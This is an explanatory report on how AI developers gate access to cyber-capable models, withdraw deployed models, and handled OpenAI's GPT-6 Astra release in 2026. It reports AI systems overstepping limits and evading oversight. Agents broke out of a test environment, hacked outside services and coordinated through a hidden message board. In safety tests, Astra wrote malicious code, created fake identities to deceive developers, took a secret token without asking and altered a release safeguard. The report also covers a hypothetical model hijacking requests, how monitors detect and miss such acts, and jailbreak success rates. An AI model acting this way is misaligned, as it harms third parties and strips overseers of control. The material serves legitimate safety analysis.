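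Anthropic has since opened the restricted version to more users. A US export-control order interrupted access in June, but Anthropic restored it and in October opened Mythos to applicants in three tiers. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version now available to vetted organisations and reports one measure of how much the public safeguards reduce performance. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which is the same model, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The reduction is small on this test, but it could be much larger for someone whose job is to write exploits.

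Vetting users did not guarantee that only they could reach the model. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on a news aggregator, links to a report that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. This is weak evidence of how serious the breach was, but a developer should expect this kind of failure when dozens of organisations hold accounts for a model that criminals want.

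### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI started with more users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification and later added higher tiers for users who gave more proof that they were defenders. In April, according to TestingCatalog, the company expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a fine-tuned model that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled software for flaws without its source code.

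By June the programme was part of a wider initiative called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as a more open but still controlled alternative to Anthropic's approach. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. The table compares them with the three tiers Anthropic introduced in October.

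| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and finding and confirming flaws | Approval of an individual covers only that person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users, after a review in collaboration with the US government |
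| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on most models, including Astra, and access to special cyber models | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individual defenders differently. Anthropic includes Mythos in every tier and adjusts the safeguards for the work, so an independent researcher can now apply for a model that only about 50 organisations had in April. OpenAI lets individuals use Astra, but only with the same safeguards as everyone else. Anthropic's approach helps more defenders, but it relies more on filters to distinguish defensive work from attacks.

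OpenAI also limits use within an approved customer's organisation. A company must turn on Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and must keep it away from products that its own customers use. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface can reach it only from network addresses they have registered. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen login and make it harder for a customer to pass the model on by accident. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users. SiliconANGLE reports that customers cannot use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in live production systems.

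Most of the results OpenAI has reported come from its own engineers. According to SiliconANGLE, they used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two high-severity flaws in Chrome and three critical ones in a widely used database. These findings, together with the much larger counts for Firefox and Linux that OpenAI reported in November, are good evidence that the models can help skilled defenders. A regulator could learn little from them about whether the vetting works. To judge that, it would need to know how many approved accounts the company had closed for misuse, how long the misuse lasted before anyone noticed, and how many legitimate applicants the company had turned away.

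### Large incumbents and the time defenders gain

Selective access gives AI developers influence over other companies' businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security companies were rushing to get the newest models into their products. A developer can charge for access while presenting the limits as a safety measure, so it has a commercial interest in deciding who counts as trustworthy. Companies without access may fall behind equally careful competitors that have it.

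The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which already had big security teams. Small utilities and volunteer programmers are often less able to protect themselves. Some experts in the 2024 survey worried that identity checks would exclude certain users, and one warned that staged deployment could create inequality.

Anthropic defends limited access mainly on the grounds that it gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that forecast is right, waiting until every defender could have access would have used up much of the time available.

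The value of this head start depends on how fast people can repair software. Suppose defenders find 10,000 serious flaws at the start and maintainers can fix 1,000 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, 4,000 flaws will still be unfixed. If maintainers could fix 2,000 a month, they would fix them all in five months. Paying for repairs may therefore do as much good as keeping the model restricted for longer. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security, but the credits pay for use of its models, and volunteers still have to find time to check the results.

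Giving large organisations access first is easiest to justify when their software is widely used. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including their competitors. The case is weaker when a security company uses the model to improve something it sells, because the benefit goes mainly to that company and its customers. Anthropic separates these uses to some extent. Its ordinary approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, and a company that wants to use the model to serve customers must apply again for each service or product.

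Smaller firms have a better chance of getting access than they did in April. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has recently been publicly credited with discovering a flaw or holds a recognised accreditation. Otherwise, it needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These are reasonable checks of competence, but a capable new firm may not meet them. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but demand has slowed reviews, and a competitor that already has access can keep using the model while a new applicant waits.

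A regulator could keep most of the security benefit while limiting the developer's power to favour particular companies by requiring the developer to publish its criteria, decide applications within a fixed time and give rejected applicants reasons they can challenge. It could also ask an independent body to review a sample of the decisions. At present, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

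## Pulling back a model already in use

A risk level can turn out to be wrong after release even if the developer has not changed the model. Users may find a better way of prompting it, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it, and any of these can bring out an ability that testers missed. The developer then has to limit or withdraw a model that people already rely on. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give that name to the measures a developer can take and describe how to prepare for them.

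### Why a classification can fail after release

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send each hour. Some customers had been trying to build unsupervised agents from the model, but their software hit the old limit within minutes and stopped. Under the higher limit the agents work, and start-ups begin selling them to the public. Journalists then discover that one group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips.

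The model in this story is the same one the company tested. A rule like OpenAI's, which calls for retesting after a significant change in the conditions of use, helps only if someone realises that raising the limit is such a change. Staff may see it as a routine commercial decision.

Some dangers also appear only outside the laboratory, when a model interacts with other companies' software or when criminals think of a use that testers did not. Tech Policy Press (2024) noted that people had already used better prompts and scaffolding to get new abilities from released models, and judged the resulting incidents relatively harmless because the models of the time were weak. That reasoning no longer applies to hacking, since models can now find and exploit serious flaws unaided.

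### The range of corrections

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has many options short of switching it off. The table lists the main strengths and weaknesses of each of the five categories that O'Brien and colleagues use.

| Correction | Examples | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking accounts, or admitting only approved customers | The developer knows whom to block or whom to trust | Attackers open new accounts |
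| Limiting frequency | Capping prompts, users or the number of applications | The harm depends on volume, as with disinformation | A single dangerous answer may be enough |
| Restricting features | Filtering answers, switching off fine-tuning, limiting how much text the model can process at once | The danger comes from one identifiable ability | Products that need the feature stop working |
| Restricting uses | Banning high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from the web and other tools | The model is unsafe only in certain settings | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
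| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market | The developer can't find or isolate the cause | Every customer loses the service |

Developers can combine these measures. A list of approved customers is especially useful because it lets a developer cut off the public while an emergency service keeps its access. The developer has to draw up the list before an emergency, while there is still time to check who is on it.

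A company can shut down a model by taking it off the market, along with any older versions that may have the same fault, or by cutting power to the machines that run it. Shutdown can also mean decommissioning the model, which may involve deleting data or destroying equipment. O'Brien and colleagues add a moratorium, under which the model stays offline until an independent reviewer approves its return. Decommissioning offers the most lasting protection against reuse, but a company that deletes its only copy of the model may never learn what went wrong. It is usually better to keep a copy under strict security until investigators have finished.

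### One response from start to finish

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of pulling back a model into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, adapting a NIST guide to computer security incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that governments have used a similar four-stage system for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, and that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted one for AI emergencies.

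During preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and decides what evidence of each would require action. It names the people who can act, trains them, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues also want contracts to state that the developer may restrict the model, so that it isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it promised uninterrupted service.

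In a scenario adapted from one of their examples, a monitoring system flags a user who seems to be designing a dangerous pathogen. An analyst has to establish whether the incident is real. The user might be a tester the company hired to send such requests, or the system might have flagged ordinary research by mistake. If the threat looks real, the analyst alerts the head of the security team, who can call in outside biologists and the company's senior managers.

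Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI, sets a timetable for the next steps. Within the first hour, staff should block known harmful inputs, turn on filters or restrict access. They should not wait to find the cause, because a gap in a filter can let through thousands of harmful answers before a reviewer sees one. In the pathogen case, the quickest step is to disable the user's account. If the user has already shared the design, this won't stop it from spreading, but it may stop the user from getting another.

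During the first 24 hours, staff extend the block to variants of the same request. Because other users may know the trick, the developer might also move everyone to an older model except customers whose safety depends on the current one. O'Brien and colleagues say the developer should inform the government and any other developers whose models may share the fault, and contact safety-critical customers before other customers.

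Repair takes days or weeks. Engineers may retrain the filter or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. The model keeps its risk level unless the repair removes the dangerous ability itself.

Microsoft warns that one successful test cannot confirm a repair, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. If a fault still appears in 1% of attempts, 100 independent tests have about a 37% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 300 tests without the fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with stated conditions for ending it.

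O'Brien and colleagues would ideally have outside auditors and testers check the repair before the model returns to use. They set an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and some models might never return. But reviewers can judge only what they are allowed to examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out that outside experts could help investigate dangerous behaviour, but the companies would still control their access. Under a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, an external auditor should assess whether each company's controls work, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory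 requirements.

Microsoft counts its first hour from when staff declare an incident, which may be long after the harm began. Suppose a faulty filter lets through five dangerous answers an hour. Containing it within an hour of the declaration allows at most five more, while taking a day allows 120. But if nobody notices the fault for three weeks, users will already have received about 2,500. A regulator judging a company's response should therefore ask how long the company took to notice the problem as well as how long it took to act.

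### Automatic and human triggers

Some harms happen too fast for people to discuss how to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They compare AI developers with nuclear plants, which shut down automatically when sensors detect certain conditions. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a new pathogen also has to act automatically, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user.

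Most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. It catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% would be real. They may start to ignore the alerts, and a system that shut the model down at every alert would make it unusable.

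Whether to automate a response depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, h the harm per hour from a real incident, d the number of hours a person needs to decide, and C the cost of restricting the model needlessly. If the restriction would stop the harm and the person would decide correctly, an automatic response is better when

p × h × d > (1 − p) × C.

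If p is 1%, h is $100,000 an hour and d is two hours, waiting costs $2,000 on average. Temporarily suspending an account might cost an innocent customer $100, so the system should do it automatically. A needless shutdown might cost $10 million, so a person should decide. This is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic measures. If the possible harm is a pandemic, though, h is so large that even an expensive automatic response may be justified.

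Another of their scenarios shows how an automatic trigger can react late. One copy of a model starts hijacking requests that users have sent to other copies, to get more computing power for its own task. At first, about 15% of answers are unrelated to the users' questions, rising to 30% within the next hour. People see only about a tenth of those answers, since software handles the rest, and only people can mark an answer as unsatisfactory. The company has set its system to cut off most users when unsatisfactory answers reach 3%. If that percentage covers all answers, the trigger works only once about 30% of them are unrelated to the questions, even if users report every bad answer they see.

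The automatic cut-off also leaves a few essential customers connected, and they keep receiving wrong answers. Staff work out that something has broken into the system, and at around 5 a.m., with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down without further approval, as the prepared plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Sharing authority makes a needless stop more likely, but it avoids losing hours while one executive is out of reach.

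RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that developers' published frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It adds that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The threshold should therefore be set at early signs, such as a model trying to get around its permissions, even though some of those signs will turn out to be harmless.

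### Withdrawals and rollbacks so far

Developers have withdrawn models quickly when the fault was obvious and few customers depended on them. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that had begun producing abusive messages, after 16 hours. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text that invented facts, after three days. Neither case involved severe risk as frontier safety frameworks define it. O'Brien and colleagues note that other companies had too little time to build these models into their products, and worry that developers will hesitate more to withdraw a model that other companies' products use.

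In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a far more widely used product. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April as a quick remedy, then began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Before the release, some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and favourable trials with users. Flattery can harm vulnerable people, but this case did not involve a severe-risk threshold either. The rollback was relatively easy because OpenAI still had a version that customers had been using days earlier.

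In a case from August 2026, a developer left a faulty model in service. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, a short news brief by Scott, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in response to ten out of ten direct requests, although the company's rules forbid it. A researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty programme but received only automated replies. The model was handling about 1.17 million requests a day through Anthropic's developer API. Explicit content is not a severe risk, and withdrawing a heavily used model over it might well do more harm than good. Still, the case shows that a known fault can persist in an older model after public attention has moved to newer ones.

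The 2026 cases that did concern severe risk were different. The interruption to Claude Mythos in June followed a government order, and OpenAI's August pause covered internal work on the unreleased Astra. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports another pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, but it did not have to withdraw a working product from customers.

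The voluntary withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that a developer would act as quickly against a severe risk. Millions of users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and many complained. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon has a strong reason not to report it, so the company would have to find the problem through its own monitoring.

### What companies have published about their plans

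In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in AI development, compared what five companies had published about responding to a model that tries to escape human control. It looked for a written plan that says which permissions the company would revoke, who could keep working with the model and when the company would switch it off. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says Guidelight judged the companies on six practices, including monitoring models' activity inside the company, pausing work when suspicious behaviour increases, and using independent auditors.

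OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5. It had no formal public plan for future incidents, but it had paused work several times after security incidents and described what had to happen before the work resumed. Google and xAI came next, and Anthropic and Meta came last. Because the scores partly depended on public responses to past incidents, a company with fewer incidents would have had fewer chances to score.

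Guidelight used only public documents, so a low score does not prove that a company has no plan. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work, limiting its deployment or taking it offline, and had used that process. Inc. Russia reports that Google said the comparison did not reflect all its security measures, but that it did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

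Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in the same report, suggested a legal reason for the silence: a company that breaks a very specific public promise could face a claim for deceptive advertising. That risk helps explain why companies write vaguely, but vague commitments give outsiders little to hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of published frameworks, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. A regulator could avoid the legal problem by requiring companies to submit detailed plans confidentially and rehearse them in front of an inspector. Microsoft's guide recommends at least one such exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario.

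### Customers and partners

A model becomes harder to withdraw as more customers build it into their work. A shutdown can break their products, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that customers keep an older model, ordinary software or human staff ready to take over. But a replacement may not work with the customer's product. For example, a product that sends the model long documents will fail with a version that accepts only short ones. Customers should therefore test the replacement while the main model is still working.

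Even a partial restriction can cut off people it wasn't meant to affect. Scott reports that several security researchers outside the United States and Europe suddenly lost access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify their identities again. A company that cuts off thousands of accounts in an emergency will probably make many such mistakes, so it needs a quick way to correct them.

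The developer also has a financial reason to wait: if it withdraws the model, it loses revenue, may owe refunds, and may lose customers to a competitor that has the same fault but has not acted on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool part of the cost, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules to stop members from taking risks at the others' expense. Pooling would help with the direct losses but not with the permanent loss of customers.

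Partners that offer the model can also complicate a withdrawal. Opus 4.6, for example, was also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The developer can stop answering requests that a partner passes on, but a partner that runs its own copy of the weights has to switch that copy off itself. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to oblige such partners to follow the developer's decision, and want developers to record every place where a model runs. Without that record, a company could announce a withdrawal while a copy kept serving customers elsewhere.

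### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot fully pull back a model once the public has its weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with frontier-level performance whose weights anyone can download. Its developer could stop offering the model on its own servers, but could not delete the copies on other people's machines or force their owners to install a safer version.

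Published or leaked weights can also weaken another company's defences. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks a powerful model, and attackers use it to devise prompts that get past the filters on a competitor's model. The competitor cannot fix its filters fast enough, so it removes its model from the market. It cuts off even approved customers, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into their accounts.

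Cloud companies offer a partial remedy. Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of computing power, which most operators rent, so a cloud company could identify a customer running a dangerous model and shut the model down. This could stop a public service built on the model, but it would do little about a group with its own hardware. A cloud company may also find it hard to tell which model a customer is running.

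A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs a much larger safety margin before release. Suppose a model now scores 55 on some test and becomes dangerous at 70, and better prompting and tools add five points every six months. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can release it, retest it every six months and restrict it before it reaches 70. If the developer publishes the weights and the model stays useful to attackers for three years, the score could rise 30 points, to 85. To stay below 70 throughout, the model would have to score below 40 at release.

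The gains may slow down, and society may build defences in the meantime, so a smaller margin could be enough. But outsiders can fine-tune published weights, which may add more than prompting does. Offering the model only through the developer's servers for several months before publishing its weights would reveal some unforeseen uses while the developer can still withdraw it. Regulators should not automatically extend approval of a hosted model to its weights, because the hosted model's classification can rely partly on the developer's ability to correct a mistake, and publication removes that ability.

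## The process in use: OpenAI's Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that the model might warrant a Critical rating for cyberattack. In between, it stopped part of its work on Astra, strengthened its safeguards, confirmed the rating and judged the remaining risk acceptable. This was the first time the company had to apply its rule for Critical models.

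| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | Work that OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July | No public rating | After a breach by a different model, it paused research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run and many Astra jobs on hold |
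| 28 August | Rating not yet confirmed | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards for release | Kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 3 September | Released | Limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers |

### The breach in July

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary.

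OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the breach and that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the weak point was the research environment, where OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered most dangerous.

OpenAI first paused research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of job before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. The tasks often involve running code and using tools, so a capable model can do damage during training.

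The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had a different cause from the hold on Astra. OpenAI paused the training because its security had failed, and it would have had reason to do so even if Astra had scored well below Critical. Press coverage tended to merge the pause and the hold because OpenAI described both on 18 August.

### What stopped in August and what continued

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. Its evidence was a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside testers, whose systems could otherwise become the next way for the model to get out.

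No government agency seems to have ordered the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February.

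By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI also ran smaller training jobs to check its safeguards before starting the largest one. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* concluded that this was not a development freeze, since product work and most research continued. OpenAI called it "pacing", which also does not imply a freeze.

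OpenAI's hold on the large training run until 28 August slowed future versions of Astra. Building and testing safeguards caused most of the delay to the version that customers received, so the length of the training pause is a poor measure of how long OpenAI held back the product.

OpenAI also described its new monitoring system on 18 August. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This monitoring accounts for the roughly 20% increase in computing.

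Under these rules, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That response time would have been quick enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system after studying that incident, and an attack that took less than an hour could finish before the rules required anyone to stop it.

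### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A Critical rating requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or attack one in a new way. OpenAI based its rating on automated tests and on longer trials that its own experts supervised.

One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in 70% of its attempts at each flaw would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect score. Astra's training data may also have included information about some of the flaws.

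To reduce that problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while producing far less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. Finding and using these new flaws is better evidence for a Critical rating than the perfect score, because turning a known flaw into an attack is only half of the threshold.

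The expert-supervised trials tested both halves. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

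An outside company, Irregular, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

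The published evidence falls somewhat short of the literal threshold, which refers to "many" systems, because OpenAI describes only two successful attacks on hardened products. The company may have stronger evidence that it cannot publish, since it is withholding product names and technical details to protect software that may still be unpatched. Still, a model that can break into a current browser in under two days warrants the strictest safeguards, and waiting for it to succeed against many more targets would have been hard to justify.

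OpenAI also built 22 challenges around software similar to components of its own internal systems. Astra broke 10 of them, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking one of the actual components would not by itself let the model escape, because further barriers surround them, but OpenAI could no longer assume that a single layer of isolation would contain it.

### Safeguards against malicious users

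OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them. Refusals alone would still not be enough, because at Astra's refusal rate, someone who sent 20 independent prompts of this kind would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

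OpenAI ran that test without its other protections. In normal use, classifiers screen for harmful cyber content, and for riskier uses the system can withhold an answer during a second check for danger. Accounts that look suspicious get a stricter version of Astra's refusal rules. OpenAI's own testers, who could see Astra's hidden reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four outside organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

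At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates that a flaw is usable) with standard safeguards, and 92% in the Daybreak Blue configuration, which has looser limits. A badly chosen or compromised account is therefore much more dangerous in that configuration.

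### Harm from the model itself

After the July breach, OpenAI built a test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. It planted an improper shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure and checked whether a model would exploit it instead of doing the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the shortcut in about 55% of tests at its highest reasoning setting. Astra did not take it in any test.

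The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test and got a different result. It gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the task, created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, or first made useful contributions to win their trust. Other AI models simulated every outside system, so no one was harmed.

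Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore greatly reduced the behaviour, but whoever writes them has to anticipate the route that needs forbidding. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to.

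Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12% figure is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond the limits set for them. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

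OpenAI also reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token and used it to read workplace messages without asking. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed software releases only from reviewed code. Astra took such actions in only about one task in 1,600, but at that rate a widely used agent could still take many of them.

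OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring from its own staff's use to most outside use of Astra's tools. The system checks the model's work as it goes and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI warns that it may miss problems or act only after harm has occurred. Some requests through the developer API carry no record linking them together, so the system can flag them but cannot pause the work automatically. OpenAI also found that Astra's behaviour was generally harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

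### The decision to release

In its final assessment, OpenAI considered three kinds of cyber disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It argued that a malicious user would face refusals, filters, account checks and limits on access. It relied mainly on Astra's training to guard against harm from the model itself, with monitoring as a second defence. After reading a fuller internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and company leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

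The public summary reports many test results, but not the score that each safeguard had to reach or an estimate of how likely the three disasters remained. It shows that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the tests, but an improvement over the previous model is not enough when the new one is considerably more dangerous. Readers cannot tell how close the decision was or whether AISI's result could have changed it.

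Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere. This was already true on 3 September, and it would have been more useful to customers before they began giving Astra access to their systems.

### How OpenAI's conduct compares with its rule

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it specifies a Critical standard for safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risk. Whether the company followed the rule depends on when the halt should have begun and what counts as specifying a standard.

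If the halt applied only after a formal rating, it began on 1 September, and pausing work in August was more than the rule required. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed the rating. This reading suits developers, because the halt would start only when the company finished its own assessment, and the new safeguards might be ready by then.

There is a good case for starting the halt on 7 August instead. OpenAI compared its response to the precautionary approach it took to biology in 2025. Under its framework, a model forecast to reach Critical also needs additional safeguards during development. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until a Critical standard existed, but it continued some of the training under the new controls.

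OpenAI could answer that those controls were the standard. It had set stricter requirements by 7 August, and work that met them could continue. But on 18 August it said it had defined stronger requirements over the weeks since the July breach and had only started to implement them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had a complete set of requirements when it allowed the first Astra jobs to continue.

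OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before the release. Its August and September announcements and its system card describe many individual measures, but none sets out general requirements for Critical models. The rule requires the company only to specify the standard, so an internal document might satisfy it. A regulator checking compliance would need to see that document and its date.

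OpenAI's approach was stricter than the written halt rule in one respect, because each paused job had to meet the new controls before it could resume. It probably reduced risk more than a complete halt that required only a document to end. It was also harder to verify than a promise to stop everything, because only the company knows which jobs it paused.

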